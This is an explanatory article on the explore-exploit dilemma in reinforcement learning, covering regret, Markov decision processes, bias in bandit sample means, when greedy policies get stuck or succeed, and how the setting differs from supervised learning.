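# The explore-exploit dilemma and why reinforcement learning combines statistical inference with control

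## What are exploration, exploitation, inference and control?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to behave by acting. An agent, such as a program or a robot, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start it does not know how its environment works, so it can use an action to learn as well as to collect reward. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on current estimates, while exploration means choosing an action at least partly for what it will reveal. The two often call for different actions, and the explore-exploit dilemma is the question of how to divide choices between them.

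The dilemma is also why researchers describe reinforcement learning as a combination of two older subjects, statistical inference and control. Statistical inference means working out what an unknown source of data is like, and control means steering a system towards a goal. A reinforcement learning agent has to do both with the same actions. The argument for treating them as one problem is that the agent generally cannot do them well one at a time.

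Suppose someone has ten lunches left in a town. They know from hundreds of visits to one restaurant that six in ten lunches there are good. Another restaurant has just opened, and we assume its rate of good lunches is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first lunch there has a 0.5 chance of being good. Someone who only exploits will never try the new restaurant, because its current estimate of 0.5 is lower than the familiar restaurant's 0.6.

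A different plan is to try the new restaurant once, stay with it if the lunch is good, and otherwise return to the old one permanently. A good first lunch raises the estimate for the new restaurant to 2/3. The plan therefore yields an expected 0.5 good lunches on the first day and about 0.63 on each of the next nine, which is the average of 2/3 and 0.6. The expected total is 6.2 good lunches, compared with 6.0 for never trying the new restaurant. The plan breaks even at four days. With only one day left, trying the new restaurant would lower the expected number of good lunches from 0.6 to 0.5.

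### States, values and regret

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the standard model. An agent receives some indication of the current state of its environment, chooses an action, and then learns its reward and the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In one example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units and lands in state 15. When it later takes action 2 in state 65 again, it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, as long as their probabilities stay fixed.

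A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such an environment mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an average reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Because an action changes the state, it also changes which rewards are within reach later. The value function of a policy π captures this. It gives the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from there:

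$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

Here r_0, r_1, r_2, ... are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026), a review for physicists, describes a robot that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in a warehouse and has a 10 percent chance of breaking down at every step. This risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, so a goal five steps away is worth about 0.59 and one fifteen steps away about 0.21.

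The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right]$$

In words, the value of a state under the best policy is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. The equation turns a decision about a whole future into a chain of one-step decisions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both fields, describes a standard way to solve it: compute the value function of some policy, switch to a higher-value action in each state that has one, and repeat until no state does. Anyone who has r and p can calculate the best policy this way without taking any action in the world.

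A bandit is the special case with only one state. The agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know, and its choices do not change the situation it faces next. The lunch problem is a bandit with two arms. William Thompson studied bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where learning which treatment is better means giving some patients the worse one. The name came later, from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.

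Regret measures the cost of not knowing. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and X_t the reward that the agent receives in round t, the regret over n rounds is

$$R_n = n\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\right]$$

For an MDP, the optimal value V* replaces nμ*, and the rest is the same. Suppose that the new restaurant serves good lunches 80 percent of the time. A visitor who never tries it then misses 2 good lunches on average over the ten days, while one who follows the plan with one trial misses 0.36. If the true rate is 30 percent, never trying it loses nothing and the trial loses 1.11 good lunches on average, mainly because a lucky first lunch can mislead the visitor into staying. Exploration can therefore increase regret in some environments. Kaelbling and colleagues preferred regret to measures such as the speed of learning because it penalizes mistakes whenever they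 occur, including those that an agent makes in order to learn.

### An unknown source and a known system

Pure statistical inference uses data to draw conclusions about a source that is not fully understood, without changing that source. For example, estimating the average height of a population does not change anyone's height. Pure control starts with a known system. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) defines the optimal control problem as taking actions in such a system to maximize cumulative reward. For an engineer guiding a rocket to its target on the least fuel, the equations of motion are known and the difficulty is computing the thrust.

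In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) distinguishes an inference culture from a control culture. The central task of the inference culture is to understand the world, and economists, who belong to it, focus on estimating how people and markets behave. Reinforcement learning researchers belong to the control culture, whose central task is to act, and they have usually had a simulator in which they could experiment almost freely.

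Pure inference and pure control are both idealizations. Statisticians also design experiments, and Thompson's medical trials were first a statistical problem. Control engineers have worked on systems with uncertain dynamics since the 1960s, in a field called adaptive control. Vernade and colleagues point out that in adaptive control, the movements that reveal most about a system can conflict with keeping it steady. The narrow senses of inference and control are still useful here because they separate two difficulties that occur together in reinforcement learning.

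Inference requires a way to represent what the agent does not know. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the environments it might be in, and updates it with data to get a posterior. If an arm either pays off or does not, and every payoff rate is equally likely at first, Kaelbling and colleagues give the probability that the next try pays off as (w + 1)/(n + 2) after n tries with w payoffs. One good lunch in one visit gives 2/3, the figure used above.

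The same rule shows the difference between chance and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Suppose one restaurant has no recorded visits and another has served 500 good lunches in 1,000 visits. The rule gives both a probability of exactly 0.5 that the next lunch is good. A good lunch would then raise the estimate to 0.67 for the unvisited restaurant, but only to 0.5005 for the well-known one. Almost all the uncertainty about the well-known restaurant is due to chance, which more visits cannot remove, while much of the uncertainty about the unvisited one is epistemic and will shrink with more visits. Exploration is only useful where there is epistemic uncertainty to reduce, so an agent that stores only an estimate of 0.5 for each restaurant lacks the information it needs to decide where exploring is worthwhile.

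Reinforcement learning has the objective of a control problem and the unknowns of an inference problem. The agent wants to solve the Bellman equation but doesn't know r and p, so it has to learn what it needs from the rewards and transitions it experiences. *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that if the model were fully known, exploration would be unnecessary and the problem would be classical stochastic control. If no reward were at stake, the agent could gather data wherever they were most informative, and the problem would be one of inference and experimental design. Combining inference with control also changes what counts as a good estimate. Our visitor only needs to know whether the new restaurant's rate of good lunches exceeds 0.6, not the exact rate.

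### The thesis and the three claims inside it

In the best-known short statement of this view, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) call reinforcement learning a "statistical inference problem wrapped in a control problem" in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. O'Donoghue also co-wrote the 2020 paper, whose abstract opens with the plainer statement that reinforcement learning "combines a control problem with statistical estimation". Both papers criticize a popular method of recasting reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference.

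The idea is much older than the phrase. Kaelbling and colleagues wrote in 1996 that a reinforcement learner must explicitly explore its environment, and counted this as a major difference from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answers. They thought the most important difference, though, was that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation as "largely absent in other learning paradigms".

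In the 2023 paper, the "wrapped in" sentence comes at the end of a short chain of three claims. Each claim can be false even if the one before it is true.

The policy shapes the data because the agent sees only the result of the action it took. The visitor learns about the new restaurant only by eating there, and what they learn affects where they have lunch next. If a local newspaper reliably reported every evening on that day's lunch at both restaurants, the visitor could exploit every day and learn just as fast. Because earlier results affect later choices, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes, data from an adaptive experiment violate the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from one fixed distribution.

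Tarbouriech and colleagues infer from this that an agent needs to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that lead to states whose value is uncertain to it. Otherwise, a mistakenly low estimate can persist. Someone who wrongly believes the new restaurant is bad stays away, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. Blumenthal and colleagues explain a classic theorem, the Lai-Robbins bound. For any strategy that learns efficiently whatever the true payoff rates of two arms, regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. This is because a run of bad luck can always make the better arm look worse, and only continued testing guards against it. Tarbouriech and colleagues' inference also requires a future long enough for the agent to benefit from exploring. With three lunches left, no plan that includes the new restaurant beats staying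 with the old one, even though the visitor's choices still shape the data.

The strongest claim, from Tarbouriech and colleagues, is that the agent must tackle inference and control simultaneously "for good data efficiency". Without that condition the claim would be false, because an agent can gather data for a set period, estimate the environment, and then act on the estimate for the rest of its time. Companies do this when they test two versions of a web page on a fixed number of users and then adopt the winner. The two tasks can also be described separately even when they are coupled. *Collect & Infer* (2021) defines one operation that generates a data set and another that computes a policy from it, then joins them in a single objective that measures the data by the quality of the policy they lead to.

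The harm from separating inference and control varies in size, and the lunch problem is small enough to calculate it exactly. A visitor who fixes the number of trial lunches in advance, then settles on a restaurant, can expect at best 6.2 good lunches out of ten, with either one or two trials. Four trials lower this to 5.96, which is worse than never exploring. A visitor who reconsiders after every lunch, weighing both the meal and what it would reveal, can expect 6.37. The joint solution is therefore better, as the thesis holds, but in this problem it beats a well-chosen trial period by only about a sixth of a lunch.

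## Why does a policy shape the data it later sees?

An agent's experience forms a trajectory: a first state, an action, the reward and new state that follow, another action, and so on. The policy and the environment take turns in producing it, so the probability of a trajectory τ of T steps is a product of two kinds of terms:

$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}$$

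Here h_t is everything the agent has experienced up to its choice at step t, including the current state. The agent knows the policy terms and can change them, but the environment terms are unknown to it and outside its control.

Suppose a cleaning robot is either in a hall or in a cellar. In the hall it can sweep, which keeps it there, or try the cellar door, which opens half the time. In the cellar it can sweep or climb back to the hall, which always works. One policy tries the door with probability 0.5 at every step in the hall and always climbs back from the cellar immediately. Under this policy, the robot might find the door stuck, try again and get through, then climb back. Leaving rewards aside, the policy chooses these three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their outcomes also have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the trajectory has probability 0.0625. If the policy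 instead tries the door with probability 0.1, the same trajectory has probability 0.0025, which makes it 25 times less likely in an unchanged environment.

If we divide the probability of a trajectory under one policy by its probability under another in the same environment, the environment terms cancel. The policy terms cancel when we compare two candidate environments using one recorded trajectory. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) accordingly defines the likelihood of a model of the environment from environment terms alone. An agent that compares environments by Bayes' rule therefore needs no correction for its own policy, provided that it chose its actions using only the recorded history. But the policy still determines which trajectories occur, and some trajectories distinguish between environments much better than others.

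The occupancy measure of a policy condenses this into one number for each pair of state and action, namely the share of its time that the policy spends on that pair:

$$d_{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

In T steps the agent can expect T · d_π(s, a) records of the pair. It can also expect a total reward of

$$T\sum_{s,a} d_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The same numbers thus fix what the agent earns and what it gets data about, so it cannot choose the two separately.

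Each visit to the cellar lasts one step, so in the long run the share of time the robot spends there equals the share it spends in the hall multiplied by its chance of getting through the door.

| Chance of trying the door | Hall, sweep | Hall, try door | Cellar, climb | Cellar, sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 85.7% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

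Every entry in the last column is zero. Even the robot that spends a fifth of its time in the cellar never learns how much dirt it could pick up there.

Suppose the robot now learns as it works, and sweeps in the cellar on some of its visits. It estimates the value of each action from the data its policy produces, then revises the policy, which changes the proportions of the data it collects next. If the first few sweeps in the cellar happen to find little dirt, the robot lowers its estimate and tries the door less often, say with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. Its records from the cellar fall from about 200 in a thousand steps to about 50, so the evidence that could correct the estimate arrives at a quarter of the earlier rate. If the robot stops trying the door, it gets no more of that evidence. If the first sweeps had instead been unusually rewarding, the robot would have gone down more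 often and soon corrected its overestimate. This loop therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates.

### Averages that come out too low

This asymmetry affects even the average, or sample mean, of the rewards an agent has recorded for an arm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, describe bandit data as two alternating draws. The agent draws an arm, with probabilities that may depend on all earlier results, and the environment then draws a fresh reward from that arm's fixed distribution. They also suggest picturing a table, filled in before the experiment, with a column for each arm that lists the results of its first pull, second pull and so on. The policy determines how far down each column the agent gets but doesn't change the entries.

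Take two arms that each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent pulls each arm once and gives the third pull to the arm that looks better, choosing at random if they are level. There are four equally likely starts:

| First result, arm 1 | First result, arm 2 | Chance that arm 1 gets the third pull | Expected final average of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
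| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although arm 1's true mean is 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true of arm 2. After a lucky start, arm 1 gets the third pull three times out of four, and that pull lowers its average from 1 to 0.75 in expectation. After an unlucky start, it gets the third pull only one time in four, so its average usually stays at 0.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this pattern is general. Their theorem has two conditions. First, all else being equal, a higher average for an arm must never make the agent less inclined to choose it. Second, when the agent does not choose an arm, that arm's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Under these conditions, each arm's expected sample mean at any time fixed in advance is at most its true mean. The two are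 equal only if the number of times the arm is pulled does not depend on its results. Their explanation is the one in the table. An arm with a lucky record gets more pulls, which bring its average back towards its true mean, while an arm with an unlucky record gets fewer and tends to keep its low average.

No individual reward in the example is biased. If someone repeated the three-pull experiment a thousand times and pooled every pull of arm 1, they would have about 1,500 pulls and 750 rewards, which gives the correct 0.5. The bias appears when they compute an average within each run and then average across runs, because a run with a single unlucky pull then counts as much as a run with two pulls. Shin and colleagues give a formula for this. If μ_k is the true mean of arm k, μ̂_k its sample mean and N_k its number of pulls, then

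$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mu}_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}$$

The covariance measures how strongly high averages are associated with frequent pulls. In the example, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, so the bias is −0.09375 / 1.5 = −0.0625.

The effect persists even when a policy explores well. The theorem also covers upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which add a bonus to the average of any arm they have seldom tried. Nie and colleagues ran one of these, lil' UCB, for 500 rounds on three arms with true means of 2, 1.5 and 1, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. It underestimated all three means on average, though its bias for the best arm soon approached zero. With a greedy policy, the bias for the best arm levelled off instead, because the policy sometimes abandons that arm after low early rewards and never returns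 to it.

Some figures from such data are overestimates. Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's title "misleading for practitioners" because its theorem concerns an arm and a time fixed in advance, whereas analysts often use the data to choose both. Suppose someone samples an arm with a true mean of 0.5 until its first success and then reports its average. The expected figure is about 0.69, because sampling always stops right after a success. Choosing the arm from the data also inflates the estimate. If the agent in the three-pull example reports only the higher of its two averages at the end, the expected figure is 0.6875, even though the expected average for each arm is 0.4375.

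The two biases can therefore act in opposite directions in the same data. Shin and colleagues proved that when lil' UCB runs until its own stopping rule ends the experiment, the winning arm's reported mean is too high on average. A company that adopts the winner of such a test should expect it to perform somewhat worse than the test suggested. Statisticians have corrections for such data, but they cannot supply results from pulls that the agent never made.

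More data usually shrinks these errors, but only for arms that the agent keeps pulling. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that a large expected number of pulls doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In its example, an agent pulls arm 1, whose results follow a standard normal distribution with mean 0. If the first result is at least 1.96 away from 0, which has a 5 percent chance of happening, the agent switches permanently to arm 2. Otherwise it stays with arm 1 permanently. The expected number of pulls of arm 1 grows without limit as the experiment continues, yet in one run out of 20 the average for arm 1 remains at least 1.96 away from the true mean because the agent never pulls that arm again.

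### Getting stuck

A greedy policy, which always exploits, can get stuck in this way after a single observation per arm. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, and that the better arm's first reward is 0 while the other arm's is 1. The better arm's average is now 0. The other arm's average can fall but will always stay above 0, because it includes that first reward of 1. The greedy policy therefore never returns to the better arm.

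*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with true means of 0.9 and 0.1. The unlucky start then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and loses 0.8 in expected reward in every later round. The typical run is fine, but the expected regret still grows by at least 0.008 per round without end. When the means are closer, the failure is more common but the loss per round is smaller. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, and the loss is 0.1 per round, so the expected regret grows by at least 0.02 per round. A few more pulls at the start do not solve the problem in general. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), earlier work established that greedy policies still fail with substantial probability after many initial samples.

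The arms in these examples are unrelated. Often an agent knows more, for instance that similar prices lead to similar sales, so it can use results from one arm to estimate the rewards of others. Slivkins and colleagues asked when such knowledge is enough for a greedy policy to succeed. Their basic model has K arms and a known, finite set F of reward functions, each assigning an average reward to every arm. The true function f\* is in F, but the agent does not know which one it is. Starting from some initial data, the greedy policy repeatedly finds the function in F with the smallest squared error on all results so far and pulls the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

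Two definitions separate success from failure. A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if knowing its true average reward is enough to rule it out as the best arm. More exactly, the arm must be suboptimal under every function in F that gives it the same average reward as f\* does. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal arms are. A decoy is a false function in F whose best arm, a_dec, is suboptimal in reality but pays exactly what the false function predicts:

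$$f_{\mathrm{dec}}(a_{\mathrm{dec}}) = f^{*}(a_{\mathrm{dec}}) < f^{*}(a^{*})$$

where a\* is the arm that is really best. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

The lunch problem has a decoy. Suppose the old restaurant serves good lunches 60 percent of the time and the new one 80 percent, but the visitor believes the rates are 60 and 50 percent. This belief is a decoy because it makes the old restaurant the best choice and is correct about the old restaurant's rate, so no number of visits there can expose the error. If the visitor knew that the two rates added up to 140 percent, they could work out the new restaurant's rate from the old one's, and there would be no decoy.

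The theorem has two halves. Let Γ(f) be the smallest nonzero difference between f and any other function in F on any arm, and let T₀ be the number of initial rounds. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy policy's expected regret after t rounds is at most

$$T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^{*})}\right)^{2} O(\log t)$$

If there is a decoy and the initial data consist of one sample per arm, then with some probability p_dec > 0 the greedy policy pulls the decoy arm in every later round. The probability is at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^{2}(f_{\mathrm{dec}}))}$, and the expected regret is at least

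$$(t - T_0)\; p_{\mathrm{dec}}\; \big(f^{*}(a^{*}) - f^{*}(a_{\mathrm{dec}})\big)$$

To prove the first half, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the policy has pulled some suboptimal arm many times, on the order of K/Γ² up to logarithmic factors. The arm's sample mean is then very probably within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any function that gives this arm the wrong mean is off by at least Γ, so it fits the data worse than f\* does and the policy will not select it. The function the policy selects must therefore give the arm its true mean, and self-identifiability then implies that the arm is not the best under that function, so the policy does not pull it again.

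The proof of the second half relies on two unlucky events. First, the initial sample of every arm except the decoy arm falls close to the value that the decoy predicts for it. Second, the running average of the decoy arm stays close to its true mean in all later rounds. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different arms. When both occur, the decoy fits the data best in every round.

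The theorem's lower bound on the failure probability can be very small. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, and e^−200 is negligible. The theorem establishes that regret eventually grows in proportion to time, but not whether this growth would be noticeable within a realistic period. The actual failure probability can be much larger than the bound, as in the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, where it is 20 percent.

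Slivkins and colleagues then worked out which common reward structures contain decoys. Several of these structures are contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a patient's age and test results, before each choice.

| Structure | What the agent knows in advance | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with a known sum | The mean of one arm fixes the other | Succeeds |
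| Linear bandit | Reward is a weighted sum of an arm's features | Fails on almost all problems |
| Lipschitz bandit | Similar arms have similar rewards | Fails on almost all problems |
| Polynomial bandit | Reward is a polynomial function of the arm's number | Fails on almost all problems |
| Linear contextual bandit, varied contexts | Reward is a weighted sum of features that keep changing | Succeeds |
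| Linear contextual bandit, low-dimensional contexts | The same, but the features hardly vary | Can fail |
| Lipschitz contextual bandit | Similar contexts and arms have similar rewards | Fails on almost all problems |

Perhaps surprisingly, a learner can settle on a worse choice in a linear bandit, even though a few well-chosen pulls would reveal all the weights. Suppose an advertiser picks one of two pictures and one of two headlines and codes each choice as +1 or −1. The true weights are 0.8 for the picture and 0.2 for the headline, so the best advertisement scores 1.0, and the one with the right picture but the wrong headline scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The false weights 0.4 and −0.2 also give this second advertisement a score of 0.6, but they make it the best of the four. An advertiser who believes the false weights will run it indefinitely and always see the score they expect.

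Changing contexts remove this kind of decoy. If the features vary enough, any policy sees results for many different combinations of them, and together these results determine every weight. Slivkins and colleagues found that very little variation is enough in principle. Varied contexts are not enough in the Lipschitz case, because the agent knows only that similar arms in similar contexts have similar rewards, so it can't infer anything about arms far from those it has tried.

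The theorem extends from bandits to episodic reinforcement learning, where the greedy agent picks the most likely model of the whole environment and follows the best policy for it. A decoy is then a false model whose best policy is suboptimal in reality but produces the same distribution of rewards and observations in the real environment as the model predicts. For the cleaning robot, a model in which the dirty cellar is clean can be a decoy, because the best policy under that model stays in the hall, where the model is accurate. In the trajectory formula, the decoy is wrong only in environment terms that never arise under its own policy. A robot that occasionally tried the door at random could not stay stuck permanently, but this kind of exploration can take exponentially long when the reward lies at the end of a long chain of states.

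### Is exploration overrated?

There are good reasons to want a policy that never explores. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration puts the current user at risk to benefit future users and requires extra engineering, and that a platform cannot force its customers to try unpopular products. In medicine, exploration may be unethical. Greedy policies also do better in practice than their reputation suggests. Jedor and colleagues cite a large empirical comparison of contextual bandit algorithms in which the greedy policy came an extremely close second.

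Varied contexts are one reason a greedy policy can still explore. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two arms and sufficiently diverse contexts, a greedy policy's regret grows at the best possible rate. If one treatment currently looks better for older patients and another for younger ones, a doctor who always gives the better-looking treatment will keep collecting data on both. Researchers disagree about how often real contexts are diverse enough, and Jedor and colleagues doubt that many practical problems meet the condition. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) also cites an earlier warning that this passive exploration may fail when the environment changes over time.

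Randomness can also come from a constraint on the policy. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies contextual bandits in which the agent is penalized for moving away from a given reference policy that chooses actions at random. When the penalty is strong, the agent's choices stay random enough for a greedy method to learn efficiently without an exploration bonus. As the penalty weakens, the choices become more concentrated and deliberate exploration becomes useful again.

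Having very many good arms helps for a different reason. Suppose an agent has 10,000 rounds and 5,000 arms whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Trying each arm once adds about 2,500 to its regret. If the agent instead picks 100 arms at random and ignores the rest, the best of them will probably have a mean of around 0.99, and playing that arm in every round would add only about 100. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) showed that no policy can keep regret below the order of √T over T rounds once there are more than about √T arms. It also showed that a greedy policy restricted to a random subset of the arms achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are 0 or 1. The greedy policy may well abandon the best arm after a bad start, but about ten of the 100 arms in the example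 have means above 0.9, and they are unlikely to all start badly. For more general rewards, the paper proved only that the policy's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Jedor and colleagues express the same idea in a bound that holds for any fixed set of K arms with means between 0 and 1. If N_ε is the number of arms within ε of the best, and Δ_k is how far arm k falls short of the best, the greedy policy's regret satisfies

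$$R_T \le T e^{-N_{\varepsilon}\varepsilon^{2}/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

The first term becomes small only if there are many nearly optimal arms. With two arms the bound is useless, as the examples above imply it must be. In problems with a continuous range of options and an unknown degree of smoothness, however, the greedy policy has a better guarantee than MeDZO, an algorithm designed for such problems, up to a horizon of about 10⁴⁶ rounds. This compares proven upper bounds rather than actual results, but it shows how little a better growth rate can matter in practice.

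Sometimes the agent's actions do not affect the relevant data. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study problems such as inventory control, where the only unknown is an outside process like customer demand. The shop already knows how its stock and profit depend on its order and the demand, so once it has seen a day's demand, it can calculate what any other order would have earned. As with the newspaper in the lunch problem, it gets this information whatever it chooses, and the regret of pure exploitation grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. But if the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown, for every purely exploiting algorithm there is an environment in which its regret grows in proportion to time. Even in inventory control, a shop that sells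 out and records only its sales does not see the demand it failed to meet, so its order has shaped the data.

Short horizons make the most general case for greed, since a mistake that lasts until the end is cheap if the end is near. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse a family of rules for arms that pay 0 or 1. After S_i successes in N_i pulls, arm i gets the score

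$$\frac{S_i + \alpha}{N_i + \beta}$$

and the agent pulls the arm with the highest score. Setting α and β to zero gives the pure greedy policy. Positive values act like imaginary early results and make the agent slower to give up on an arm. If p₁ is the mean of the best arm, the regret is at most roughly

$$T\sum_{i}(p_1 - p_i)\,P(\text{stuck on arm } i) + (K-1)(\alpha - p_1\beta)$$

Stronger regularization, as they call the adjustment, makes the first term shrink exponentially and the second grow. The best setting depends on the horizon.

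The results support simple rules but not pure exploitation. On 100 randomly generated problems with two arms and 1,200 rounds, the rule tuned to the horizon had an average regret of 4.11. The best existing method had 4.75, and Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the posterior and acts optimally for it, had 6.04. The pure greedy policy had 42.5, and by 3,200 rounds its regret had risen to 112, almost exactly in proportion to time. Zhou and colleagues also calculate when omitting regularization is best by their bound. For two arms, this holds when the horizon is at most p₁(1 − p₁)/(p₁ − p₂)² rounds. With means p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, the limit is 24 rounds.

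Calling the winning rule "greedy" is also debatable. The analysis requires α to be at least p₁β, so the imaginary results are at least as good as the best arm really is. With α = β = 2, an arm that failed on its only pull has a score of 2/3. If the other arm then succeeds 50 times in 100 pulls, its score is about 0.51, and the agent goes back to the arm that failed. A pure greedy policy would have given that arm a score of 0 and never returned to it. The winning rule has no separate exploration step, but it does much of the same job by favouring arms the agent knows little about.

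An agent whose policy shapes its data does not always need to explore deliberately, so Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue's inference that it needs to explore is too strong as a general rule. Over a long horizon, the agent needs evidence that can reveal when the arm that looks best is not. Varied contexts, a random reference policy or an outside process can supply that evidence without deliberate exploration, and having many good arms makes it less important to find the very best one. An agent with none of these advantages has to explore deliberately to get that evidence.

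Anyone who uses a service several times has some reason to explore for their own benefit. Banihashem and colleagues tested whether this produces enough exploration in a model with two arms of unknown quality, where each user makes a few choices in a row after seeing all earlier results. Each user explores exactly as much as is worthwhile for them, and every try carries a small penalty. For any fixed number of choices per user, users still have a positive probability of abandoning the better arm for good, and the group's expected regret grows in proportion to time. Each user makes too few choices to justify the exploration that would benefit everyone who comes later.

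## How does reinforcement learning differ from supervised learning?

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. An example is a pair (x, y), such as a photograph x and the name y of the animal in it. The standard theory assumes that all pairs come independently from one fixed distribution D. The learner has a set of hypotheses, which are rules for predicting y from x, and a loss function ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is, for instance 0 for the right name and 1 for a wrong one. It aims to choose a hypothesis h with a low expected loss on new pairs:

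$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\ell(h(x), y)\,\right]$$

The learner does not know D, so it estimates L(h) by the average loss on its n examples and picks a hypothesis with a low average. This is inference without control, because a wrong guess about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reinforcement learning agent does not receive the correct action. An agent that receives a reward of 7 knows what its own action earned, but not whether another action would have earned 9.

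### One label or one outcome

A labelled example scores every hypothesis at once. With one photograph of a cat, we can check which of a million classifiers would have called it a cat, and we do not need a new photograph for each classifier. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the average over n examples can be. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and L̂(h) is the average loss of a hypothesis on the examples, then

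$$P\left(|\hat{L}(h) - L(h)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}$$

The chance that this happens for at least one of M hypotheses is at most M times as large, which is known as a union bound. If we want that chance to be at most δ, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

For a million hypotheses, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 875 examples. A billion hypotheses would need only about 1,220, because M appears inside a logarithm. Scoring a million hypotheses still takes 875 million checks, but they all use the same 875 examples.

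Now suppose an agent takes 20 actions in each episode, with two options each time, and gets a reward only if all 20 match a secret sequence. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, again about a million. A failed episode rules out only the sequence the agent tried. If every sequence is equally likely to be the secret one, even the best method needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find it.

The number of candidates only partly explains the difference. The secret sequence is a worst case because an outcome reveals almost nothing about actions the agent did not take. If the environment instead gave a small reward after each correct action, one episode would reveal the whole sequence, since an unrewarded action must be the wrong one of two. If it reported only the number of correct actions at the end, the agent could change one action at a time and would know the sequence after 20 episodes.

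### Between prediction and control

Several other kinds of learning lie between the two extremes.

| Setting | Who chooses the data | What feedback is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | A fixed source | None |
| Online learning with full feedback | An outside source, which may change over time | None once the round is over |
| Active learning | The learner picks inputs and asks for their labels | The labels of all other inputs |
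| Imitation learning | An expert, by performing the task | Rewards, and what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches |
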